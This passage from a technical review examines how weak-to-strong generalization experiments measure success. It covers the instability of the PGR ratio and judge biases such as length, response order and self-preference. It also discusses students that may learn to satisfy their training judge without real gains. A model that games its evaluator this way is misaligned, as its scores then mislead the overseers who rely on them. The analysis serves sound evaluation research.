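The largest gap is just over 5 points, and four of the six Qwen gaps are under 1 point. In the worst case, the confidence method on PKU-SafeRLHF has a PGR of 1537.5 per cent. The supervisor scored 87.97, the ceiling model 88.05 and the student 89.20, so the student gained 1.23 points across a gap of 0.08. The test has 1,222 pairs, so this PGR is a gain of about 15 pairs divided by a gap of about one. If the ceiling model had averaged two fewer correct pairs, PGR would have been about −1,500 per cent. A single accuracy of 88 per cent on this test has a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than ten times the gap.

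SEAM's PGR of −1315.4 per cent on Anthropic Helpful has a similar explanation. The supervisor scored 71.05, the ceiling model 71.31 and the student 67.63. The student's loss of 3.42 points against the supervisor, or about 80 of 2,332 pairs, is disappointing, but the ratio is so large because the ceiling model beat the supervisor by only about six pairs.

Another problem with the PKU-SafeRLHF ceiling is that it understates what a strong model can do on that test. The strong Qwen model trained on RAIL's gold labels scored 95.34 per cent on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, 7.29 points above the ceiling, without any training on that dataset. With 95.34 as the ceiling, the confidence method's PGR falls from 1537.5 per cent to 17 per cent. The strong Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.48, and even the small Llama supervisor scored 93.62 after training on RAIL, both well above the PKU-trained Llama ceiling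 of 89.28. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels, or its training pairs are less useful for learning the task.

Extreme values like these can determine which method looks best. Over the 12 combinations of dataset and model family, the PGRs calculated from the appendix average 141 per cent for plain training and 196 per cent for the confidence method. The ratio of averages reverses this ranking, with 54 per cent for plain training and 29 per cent for the confidence method. ANCHOR's ratio of averages is 105 per cent.

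Small reporting errors also change PGR a lot when gaps are this narrow. The paper's main table gives ANCHOR a gain of 2.32 points with Llama on UltraFeedback, which is a PGR of 98 per cent, just short of the ceiling. The accuracies in the appendix imply a gain of 2.90 points and a PGR of 122 per cent, clearly above the ceiling.

### Measuring transfer without dividing by a gap

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports PGR mainly for comparison with earlier work and relies on three measures in accuracy points. The first is raw gain on the dataset that both supervisor and student trained on. Out-of-distribution gain is raw gain on a different dataset, with no further training. Net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any loss on the original dataset:

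$$\text{net transfer} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max(0,\; -\text{raw gain})$$

If the student at least matches its supervisor on the original dataset, the net transfer score equals the out-of-distribution gain. Otherwise, the score is that gain minus the shortfall on the original dataset. For example, SEAM's Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but was 15.67 points worse on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.72.

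None of these measures needs a ceiling, so they still work where PGR is misleading or undefined. When the Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 59.43 per cent, the gold-trained strong model 58.40 and the ANCHOR student 56.82. The student scored lowest, but its PGR would be 253 per cent because the gap between the supervisor and the gold-trained model is negative. Its out-of-distribution gain of −2.61 points correctly shows that it did worse than the supervisor. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor and gold-trained model both scored 81.50 on RAIL, so PGR would require dividing by zero.

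The new measures still depend on the floor, which is the supervisor's own score. SEAM's gain of 9.95 points started from a supervisor that scored 52.96 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than chance. The preferred response is the longer one in 59 per cent of that dataset's pairs, so always picking the longer response would probably have beaten this supervisor. The net transfer score also counts a point lost on one dataset as equal to a point gained on another, although the datasets differ in difficulty and label noise.

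Gains on the original dataset poorly predicted gains on other datasets. With the Qwen models and PKU-SafeRLHF, SEAM had the highest PGR on its training dataset, about 4,200 per cent, but the same student was 8.49 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless and 2.67 points worse on RAIL. Plain training of Llama on UltraFeedback raised accuracy by 1.74 points on that dataset and 5.79 on HelpSteer3, but by only 0.60 on Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of the 60 comparisons on the three new measures.

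### Separating weak labels from a change of dataset

A student that does badly on a new dataset may have learned from poor labels, or the new dataset may reward different things. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* separates these causes by bringing in two gold-trained versions of the strong model, one trained on the original dataset and one on the new dataset. The student's total shortfall is its distance below the model trained on the new dataset, with all scores taken on the new test. The total has two parts:

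- The transfer part is how far the model trained on the original gold labels falls below the model trained on the new ones.
- The weak-supervision part is how far the student falls below the model trained on the original gold labels.

The Llama student with plain training on HelpSteer3 scored 54.42 per cent on Anthropic Helpful. The strong model scored 72.64 when trained on Anthropic Helpful and 60.98 when trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels. Of the student's total shortfall of 18.22 points, 11.66 come from transfer and 6.56 from weak supervision. Someone who saw only the total might attribute all of it to the weak labels.

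The transfer part averages 5.22 points over 24 combinations of training and test datasets. The weak-supervision part averages 1.15 points for plain training, 1.05 for the confidence method, 2.83 for SEAM and 0.23 for ANCHOR. So under plain training, more than four fifths of the average shortfall would remain even if the student had learned from gold labels.

Individual cases vary widely around the averages. For plain training, the weak-supervision part ranges from −1.85 to 6.56 points and is negative in 9 of the 24 cases, meaning the student beat the model trained on gold labels. Some of the transfer parts are also negative, including the two from RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF. A mean of 0.23 is therefore compatible with substantial losses in particular cases, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

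The transfer part probably reflects real differences between the datasets. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. In RAIL, the preferred response is the longer one in only 34 per cent of pairs. The paper notes that prompts, response styles and labelling rules change together in its tests, so the tests can't show which causes the loss.

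*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) supports the finding that gold labels often transfer badly. Its reward models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF did worse on UltraFeedback's test pairs than a model trained on SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. The paper attributes this to low connectivity, meaning roughly that the training pairs do not adequately cover the test comparisons.

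### Whether the recorded preferences are right

When the gap is reasonably large, a high PGR on a preference dataset is good evidence that the student learned from weak labels to predict the recorded choices almost as well as it would have from gold labels. High scores on several datasets make it less likely that the student learned only the habits of one annotation team. But annotators of different datasets can make the same mistake, and comparing the student's predictions with their labels won't reveal it.

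The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. A student that learned to score such responses lower would lose accuracy on the test, so its PGR would fall. The preference models that Anthropic trained on this data also made confident mistakes about honesty. In one comparison about American presidential elections, they scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the fluent answer, so it was unlike the model-written responses in the training data.

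Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether some labels record a preference at all. People asked for a judgment will often give one even if they had no opinion beforehand, and they may interpret the same question differently. In the two datasets the researchers examined, the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so averaging over more annotators would not remove the error. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If those judgments were used as gold labels, a reward model's measured PGR could change after the exclusion even if the model stayed the same.

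## Experiments that score generated text by a judge

Several studies have extended weak-to-strong training from reward models, which only choose between two existing responses, to models that write text. These studies usually measure success by win rate, so PGR depends on the opponent and the evaluator as well as on the three models.

### From reference answers to open-ended text

Burns and colleagues tested only how well models predict preferences. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* extended PGR to generated text in 2024 with a task called slot filling, in which a model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out the details the assistant needs, such as the name of a restaurant. Annotators had already written the correct details, so the researchers could score each output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched. As on a quiz, the ceiling was the score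 of a strong model trained on the correct answers. That model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.748, and five weak models scored between 0.651 and 0.680. The best student had a PGR of 0.668, compared with 0.828 on science exam questions.

The researchers then added preference training. The student wrote several answers to each request, and the weak models scored each answer by the probability they assigned to it. The student learned to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Its average score rose from 0.721 to 0.724, which raised PGR to 0.705. Later studies apply a similar procedure to requests that have no reference answer, which makes the ceiling much harder to define.

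### From weak labels to a win rate

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. A weak model learns from response pairs that people have labelled. It then picks the better response in each of a second set of pairs.
2. The strong model learns to imitate the picked responses. The result is the supervised baseline.
3. The strong model trains on the same pairs again, this time learning to favour the picked response over the rejected one. This step is called preference optimisation.
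4. The trained model writes responses to new prompts.
5. An evaluator compares the responses with an opponent's to give a win rate.

The most common method for the third step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with picked response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

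Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the supervised baseline, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* follows these steps with two model families. The weak models are OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the largest students are OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. The weak model learns from human labels on 30 per cent of the training pairs and labels the other 70 per cent. For comparison, the researchers also train the strong model with human labels on the same 70 per cent.

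The paper's own method weights each pair's loss by $2\sigma(d) - 1$, where $d$ is the difference between the weak model's scores for the two responses. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.76 when they differ by 2, and close to 1 when the difference is very large. The student therefore learns mostly from the pairs on which the weak model is confident.

The paper's main measure, called gold reward accuracy, is how often an existing reward model scores the trained model's response above the supervised baseline's response to the same prompt. This is a win rate with a reward model as judge, and it uses no gold labels despite its name. The paper also reports win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

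The results cover 18 combinations of dataset, model family and preference-optimisation method. On average, the reward model preferred the models trained on human labels 65.8 per cent of the time, those trained on plain weak labels 65.7 per cent and those trained with the new method 69.1 per cent. GPT-4's averages were similar, at 66.3, 66.0 and 70.6 per cent. Under both judges, plain weak labels did about as well as human labels, and the new method did a few points better than either.

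### When human-label training scores below the floor

The averages hide some cases where PGR is misleading. With the large OPT model trained by DPO on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on human labels to the supervised baseline only 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent for plain weak labels and 51.9 per cent for the new method. If the supervised baseline is the floor, at 50 per cent, and human-label training is the ceiling, the gap is −6.1 points. Plain weak labels then have a PGR of (44.6 − 50)/(43.9 − 50), or about 0.89, while the new method has a PGR of about −0.31 despite its higher win rate.

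The paper does not calculate PGR from these win rates. The ratios in the table come from applying the formula to the paper's results for DPO and two variants, IPO and rDPO, all with the large OPT model on HH-RLHF.

| Method | Human labels (%) | Plain weak labels (%) | New method (%) | PGR, plain | PGR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.9 | 44.6 | 51.9 | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| IPO | 43.7 | 33.5 | 45.8 | 2.62 | 0.67 |
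| rDPO | 46.4 | 42.1 | 55.1 | 2.19 | −1.42 |

PGR ranks the two students in the wrong order in every row, and its highest value is for the model with the lowest win rate. With the reward model as evaluator instead of GPT-4, the DPO row would have a positive gap and PGRs of 0.97 and 1.64. In the other 15 combinations, human-label training scored above 50 per cent with GPT-4 as evaluator, so the ratio has the right sign. But the new method beat human-label training in 13 of those 15, which gives a PGR above 1.

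The floor of 50 per cent is also questionable. PGR normally uses the weak supervisor's score as the floor, but the supervisor in the new method has no win rate because it cannot generate text. The researchers replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The floor is instead the supervised baseline, which is a version of the strong model, so PGR measures the gain from preference optimisation rather than the gain over the supervisor.

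The 43.9 and 44.6 per cent results may have been measured against different opponents. The strong model first imitates the responses picked by whichever labels it will train on, so the human-trained and weakly trained models start from different baselines, and each may have been compared with its own. It is also unclear whether the opponent was a baseline at all. The paper describes it as the supervised baseline, but the printed judge prompt compares the model's response with the dataset's chosen response, the one that the original label prefers.

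### Candidate ceilings for generated text

A win rate of 100 per cent means only that the evaluator always prefers the model to its opponent. A mediocre model could achieve that against a poor enough opponent and still have plenty of room to improve. On a quiz, by contrast, a score of 100 per cent means that every answer is right, and training the strong model on gold labels shows roughly how close it can get.

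**The strong model trained on human labels** is the closest equivalent to the original ceiling, since it has the same size and pretraining as the student. But unlike a gold label on a quiz, which gives the right answer, a preference label only identifies the better of two responses. Both may be bad, and a strong model may already write better than either.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses this ceiling in its preference alignment experiments. Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters supervise one with 7 billion, and GPT-4o provides the win rates. The paper's method, RAVEN, combines three weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each. In one experiment, the supervisors learn from HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs but label its harmlessness pairs. In another, they learn from preferences about summaries but label pairs from a dataset of preferences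 for human-like conversation.

| Test | Weak (%) | Plain student (%) | RAVEN student (%) | Strong, human labels (%) | PGR, plain | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.82 | 61.38 | 64.04 | 66.98 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Summaries to human-like conversation | 57.50 | 67.86 | 70.37 | 83.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Harmlessness throughout | 59.82 | 61.49 | 63.60 | 66.98 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

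The ratios are easier to interpret because the weak model also writes responses and has its own win rate, and because the human-trained model beats every student. But the weak and human-trained models' win rates are the same in the first and last rows, which is surprising because the weak models learned from different data and, according to the paper, the first test used three times as many training examples for the strong model. If the weak model's true win rate in the first row were two points lower, RAVEN's PGR would be 0.68 instead of 0.59, and the plain student's would be 0.39 instead of 0.22.

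Studies differ on whether the human-label ceiling is higher than the weak-label score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmlessness pairs with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. In one of its experiments, plain weak labels gave a reward-model win rate of 66.9 per cent and human labels gave 65.1. In the RAVEN study, human labels led by about 5.5 points. The two experiments differed in their evaluators and training details, and either could explain the disagreement.

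The ceiling can also vary within a study. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* gives three win rates for this Qwen model when trained with human labels on all of HH-RLHF: 61.8 per cent in an exploratory experiment, 71.1 in the main comparison and 72.7 with human labels on all the training pairs. The new method's student scored 75.2. With a floor of 50 per cent, the student's PGR is 2.14, 1.19 or 1.11, depending on which of the three win rates is used as the ceiling.

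The researchers also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new pairs of responses and a separate reward model labels them. Its win rate on HH-RLHF was 85.3 per cent, compared with 66.0 for ordinary DPO on human labels and 73.3 for the new method's student. The student's PGR is 1.46 with the human-trained model as the ceiling and 0.66 with the online model. The online model is not a trustworthy ceiling either, because a model trained to score well with one reward model may score well with another for reasons that have little to do with good writing.

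**The dataset's chosen response** requires no further training. If it is also the opponent, it scores 50 per cent by definition. Its quality depends on who or what wrote it, not on what the strong model can do. HH-RLHF's responses come from language models of 2022 or earlier. If the printed GPT-4 prompt is accurate, the large Qwen models beat these responses between 76 and 90 per cent of the time, so the responses cannot serve as an upper endpoint for such models.

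*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) sets a higher standard by comparing its students' text with that of a stronger model, using two versions of GPT-4. The students are 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on text written by 3-billion-parameter models. To improve this training text, the method favours words that the small model became more likely to use after preference training. The students first imitate the text, then learn by DPO to prefer it to their own responses.

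The supervision is not entirely weak, because the small models learned their preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

The paper uses two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and the more difficult Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as judge. It reports both raw win rates and adjusted ones, which are meant to remove the effect of response length on AlpacaEval 2 and of style, such as heavy formatting, on Arena-Hard. It reports no results for a strong model trained on gold labels, so it gives no PGR. The last column below shows what PGR would be with the small model as the floor and GPT-4's text as the ceiling, at a win rate of 50 per cent.

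| Measure, Qwen2.5 models | Weak model after preference training (%) | Strong model before training (%) | Student (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 34.9 | 30.2 | 51.9 | 1.13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 29.4 | 32.3 | 43.0 | 0.66 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 44.3 | 40.1 | 61.2 | 2.96 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.4 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 1.59 |

The same student recovers either two thirds of the gap or nearly three times the gap, depending on the prompts and the adjustment. Switching from win rates to log-odds would change the ratios again. The Llama student's PGRs vary less, between 0.37 and 0.68, because its supervisor was further from 50 per cent on Arena-Hard and its raw and adjusted results differ less.

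The win rates themselves are more informative. Training raised the Qwen model's raw score on AlpacaEval 2 by 21.7 points but its length-controlled score by only 10.7, so adjusting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement. The remaining improvement is large compared with the reported error of 0.4 points.

The table also shows why a student's gain over its supervisor can mislead when the strong model has already learned to follow instructions. In another experiment, the Qwen model imitated text from the small model as it was before preference training. The student's length-controlled win rate was 17.8 per cent, four points above the small model's 13.8. But the strong model had scored 32.3 before it imitated this text, so weak supervision cut its win rate by almost half.

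### Ranking responses and writing them

A small model can be nearly as good as a larger one at ranking responses and much worse at writing them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, increasing the Qwen annotator from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with human annotators on the preferred response only from 62.5 to 65.7 per cent. The difference in writing was much larger in the contrastive study, where the untrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models had raw win rates against GPT-4 of 14.3 and 30.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. A ranking test might therefore leave a gap of only a few points between two models that differ greatly in how well they write.

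A high win rate doesn't seem to require good ranking labels. In the plain method, the OPT annotator agreed with the human labels on just 52.1 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance. Yet the large OPT student's win rate under the reward model was 56.7 per cent, close to the 56.9 per cent achieved with human labels. The Qwen annotator agreed with the human labels on 52.6 per cent of pairs, and its largest student had a win rate of 81.4 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for the model trained on human labels.

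It seems unlikely that these students recovered people's preferences from labels that barely reflected them. The weak models' choices may have happened to agree with the reward model's scores more than the crowdworkers' choices did. Or much of the improvement may come from preference optimisation itself and depend little on which response the labels favour. Training a student on random labels would help separate these explanations. Either way, a PGR close to 1 on this measure would be poor evidence that the student had learned what the annotators wanted.

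Ranking existing responses is also easier than guiding a model that keeps writing new ones. In online DPO, the Qwen student's win rate on HH-RLHF was 55.1 per cent when the weak annotator labelled the responses, compared with 85.3 per cent when the separate reward model did. Both had half a billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. The researchers think the annotator did worse because it had learned from the dataset's responses, which looked quite different from the student's new ones.

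### Comparing students by win rate

A researcher can compare two students' win rates without choosing a ceiling, provided that both face the same opponent, prompts and evaluator. As judged by GPT-4, the new method in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* beat plain weak labels in 14 of the 18 combinations, lost in three and tied in one, and it beat human labels in 16. This consistency matters because the researchers trained each model only once, and any single difference in win rate is noisy. When they split the HH-RLHF test prompts into three groups, the reward-model win rate of the OPT model trained on human labels with DPO had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between groups, about as large as the new method's lead.

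The RAVEN results have a similar problem. A win rate of 64 per cent on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gap between weak and strong models in the harmlessness tests is only 7.16 points. If the three win rates had independent errors, the PGR of 0.59 would have a standard error of about 0.26.

Even a reliable lead over human-label training does not show that weak labels are better than human ones. The new method trains its annotator differently from the plain method and gives confident pairs more weight, while the human-trained model learns from every pair equally. Burns and colleagues avoided this kind of mismatch by giving the ceiling model the same extra training step as the student. The equivalent here would be to weight each human-labeled pair by the weak model's confidence. If the model trained this way caught up with the student, the student's advantage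 would come from how the pairs were weighted and not from the weak model's labels.

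## How the choice of evaluator changes the result

An evaluator can be consistently generous to one kind of text, and a larger set of test prompts won't average this away. To see what it does to PGR, let $F$, $S$ and $C$ be the scores that a trusted evaluator would give the supervisor, student and ceiling model. Let $b_F$, $b_S$ and $b_C$ be the points that the actual evaluator adds to each. The measured ratio is

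$$\text{measured PGR} = \frac{(S - F) + b_S - b_F}{(C - F) + b_C - b_F}$$

Suppose that the true scores are 40, 50 and 60, so that the true PGR is 0.50.

| Bias: floor, student, ceiling | Measured scores | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, +5, 0 | 40, 55, 60 | 0.75 |
| 0, +5, +5 | 40, 55, 65 | 0.60 |
| 0, +5, −5 | 40, 55, 55 | 1.00 |
| +5, 0, 0 | 45, 50, 60 | 0.33 |
| +5, +5, +5 | 45, 55, 65 | 0.50 |

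Five points of favour can therefore turn half the gap into anything from a third of it to all of it, depending on who receives them. If $R$ is the true PGR, the error in the measured PGR is exactly

$$\frac{b_S - R\,b_C - (1-R)\,b_F}{\text{measured gap}}$$

The same weights apply to random noise, so a bias cancels if it shifts all three scores by the same amount or multiplies every difference between them by the same factor.

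### Length and style

Judges often reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) on clinical answers. Some judges still gave high scores to long answers that had been paired with unrelated questions.

The preference varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of the models it compared but not in a fourth, Skywork. The paper also warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences, since two judges can agree with people equally often but make different mistakes.

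An evaluator's preference for longer responses can change any of the three scores. Suppose the true PGR is 0.50, the true gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the evaluator adds 5 points for every extra 100 words. The supervisor writes 200 words and the ceiling model writes 300. If the student writes 250 words, the measured PGR is still 0.50, but if it writes 350, the measured PGR rises to 0.70. PGR is most inflated when the student's responses are long and the ceiling model's are short. This combination is plausible because preference optimisation can lengthen a student's responses, while training on short human-written solutions can shorten the ceiling model's.

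### The order of the responses

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed judges each pair of responses twice, once in each order, collecting 9,312 judgments in all. The judges were open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. They chose the response shown first 77.8 per cent of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Choosing at random would change the winner in only half of pairs. These models are fairly old, so the rates may not apply to current judges.

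Order effects can shrink the measured gap between models without changing PGR. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content in a share $q$ of comparisons, and a model's true win rate is $w$. If the researcher always puts the tested model first, its measured win rate is $q + (1-q)w$. If she averages over both orders, it is $q/2 + (1-q)w$. When $q$ is the same for all three models, both designs multiply the gap by $1-q$ and leave PGR unchanged, as with random label errors. At a $q$ of 0.554, a true gap of 20 points would become about 9.

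In practice $q$ probably differs between models, because a judge has less reason to rely on the order of the responses when one is obviously better. A researcher can also introduce bias by comparing the student directly with the ceiling model and always showing the student first, so that the judge's preference for the first response helps only the student.

### Preference for a judge's own text

Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. A model might rank its own answer highly because it is the best, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer.

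All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.26). Moving up one position means beating one more of the seven competitors, so 1.22 positions equals about 17 extra wins in 100 comparisons. The preference persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 positions. The preference was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

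Judges may also favour responses from models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues compared the support a family's responses got from the judge in that family with the support they got from the other three judges. No judge assessed its own responses, so the same-family responses came from another model. For Qwen, support was 62.0 per cent from the same-family judge and 54.4 per cent from the others. Across the four families, the advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4. This average is close to the entire gap of 7.16 points between the weak and strong models in the RAVEN harmlessness tests.

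Simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi looks unbiased, at −0.4, but most of that difference arises because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse.

Other studies found less bias towards related models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for how humans and judges from other model families rated the same answers. None of its three answer-writing models got a significant advantage from related judges, and the largest estimate was 0.035 standard deviations in the opposite direction. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found modest leniency towards related models that left the ranking largely unchanged. Because results differ between studies, a researcher can't assume a standard size for this bias and subtract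 it.

The effect of a judge's bias toward related models on PGR depends on which models are related to the judge. The student and ceiling model usually belong to the same family, so a judge related to them may favour both. If the supervisor comes from a different family, this raises PGR, as in the 0.60 example. If all three belong to the judge's family, much of the bias should cancel. A judge related only to the supervisor would lower PGR.

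Training could disrupt this cancellation. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. Training a ceiling model on human-written text might make its output less predictable to the judge, while a student trained on a related model's text stayed familiar. That would favour the student over the ceiling model, but this is a guess that has not come from a weak-to-strong experiment.

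The opponent in a win rate can also be related to the judge. In the contrastive weak-to-strong study, for example, GPT-4 judged students against its own text. If that text is also the ceiling, its win rate stays at 50 per cent however biased the judge is, but a bias towards it lowers the win rates of both the supervisor and the student. If the bias lowered both by five points, the length-controlled PGR of 0.66 for the Qwen student should have been 0.87.

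### Judges that can't see the difference

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades may miss what makes the best text better. If the true scores are again 40, 50 and 60, but the judge cannot detect any improvement above 50, the measured scores are 40, 50 and 50, and PGR is 1.00 instead of 0.50. Failing to recognise the ceiling model's advantage has the same effect on PGR as a preference for the student.

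Scoring scales can fail in this way too. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to search the web and write research reports. When a judge scored each report alone on a three-level scale, about half the scores were close to the maximum. PGR could look high on this scale because good and excellent reports get the same score. The researchers then had the judge declare a win, tie or loss against a report by a stronger model. Almost every report lost, so the scores were close to zero and there was hardly any gap to divide by.

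Their eventual solution was to show the judge both reports and have it score each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. This allows finer distinctions but can't give a judge knowledge it lacks.

### Replacing the judge

Xie and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge by replacing Qwen3-4B with GPT-OSS-20B on 45 open-ended tasks. Each judge ranked the same three responses to each task. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for completely reversed ones, averaged 0.674. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks, differed in the order of one pair on 12 and of two pairs on 5. The judges agreed on the order of 113 of the 135 pairs.

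These differences could change PGR, which also depends on how three responses compare. Suppose the responses had come from a supervisor, student and ceiling model, and the first judge had ranked them in that order from worst to best. If a second judge reversed one pair, the student would rank above the ceiling model or below the supervisor, so PGR on that task would fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the second judge reversed two pairs, the ceiling model would always rank below the supervisor, making the gap negative.

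The ratio of averages would be much safer, because reversals in opposite directions offset each other. Xie and colleagues also found that the disagreements were concentrated among responses with similar scores, which are common in weak-to-strong experiments.

When a second judge gives a different result, it isn't obvious which one to believe. *mimeo* (2026) points out that it takes a panel, rather than two judges, to tell whether one judge is an outlier or the measure itself is unstable. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition also matters, changing 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal representation of the four families.

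*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests why judges disagree. It compares 19 judges on 50,013 pairs of responses, with each judge choosing an overall winner and comparing the responses on 87 attributes. Even where two judges chose opposite winners, they agreed on 72 to 98 per cent of the attribute comparisons, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. The judges seem to assess many attributes similarly but weigh them differently. If so, changing the judge changes the definition of good writing, and there may be no single PGR for the judges to agree on.

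### Training and testing with the same evaluator

The biases discussed so far exist before anyone trains the student. Using the same evaluator for training and testing adds another, because training reinforces whatever the evaluator scores highly, whether the high score reflects real quality or a mistake by the evaluator. Normally, only the student's score gets this boost, not the supervisor's or the ceiling model's.

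Using an evaluator to choose among methods has a similar effect, even if the evaluator isn't used in training. Suppose ten methods produce students whose true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator's bias towards each student also has a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to quality. The student with the best measured score will be about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be bias. With a floor of 40 and a ceiling of 60, that student's measured PGR will be about 0.72 and its true PGR about 0.61. Retesting the student on new prompts with the same evaluator would reproduce the error, but using a second evaluator whose biases are unrelated to the first's would remove it on average.

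Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, offer a rare chance to compare the two kinds of test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports. For each question, the model wrote eight reports, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. They tested different ways of turning a judge's verdicts into rewards. One used a single overall score, another scored each item of a rubric (a list of criteria) separately, a third compared every pair of reports, and the paper's own method ran small knockout tournaments.

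The same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, provided the training rewards and the main test scores. Yang and colleagues then re-scored the models with Qwen3-30B, which was not used in training. The ratios in the table come from applying the PGR formula to their results, with the untrained model as the floor and the model trained on all pairs as a stand-in for the ceiling.

| Reward method | Score, training judge | Score, new judge | Ratio, training judge | Ratio, new judge |
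|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.13 | 14.12 | 0 | 0 |
| One overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Score per rubric item | 42.79 | 24.22 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| All pairs compared | 46.25 | 35.50 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the judge reverses the order of the two middle methods. The new judge's scores varied by less than 0.1 points over three repeated evaluations, so random variation in them can't explain the reversal. Perhaps the model trained on rubric items learned to satisfy the first judge in ways that the second did not reward. The two judges may also reward different qualities in general, and it is hard to tell with only two of them. The researchers trained each model only once, so the results are better evidence about these particular models than about the methods.

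The new judge's scores did support the paper's main claim. Every tournament-trained model that Yang and colleagues re-scored beat all the models trained by other methods, so the improvement does not come only from matching the training judge. But both judges and the model they graded are Qwen models, and a judge from another family would have been a stricter test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B to provide the training rewards and the larger GPT-OSS-120B only to grade the final models. In the main comparison, training with GPT-OSS-20B gave the better average result in 15 of 16 cases. GPT-OSS-20B is probably the better judge, but it is also from the same model family as the final grader, so some of its lead could come from shared preferences.

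A good result for the student doesn't show that the training judge was accurate. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B give scores from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings, yet the models trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores separated responses that would otherwise have tied, which gave the students more information to learn from. The accuracy figures also depend on model judgments, because the gold labels were the majority vote of three models, including the final grader.

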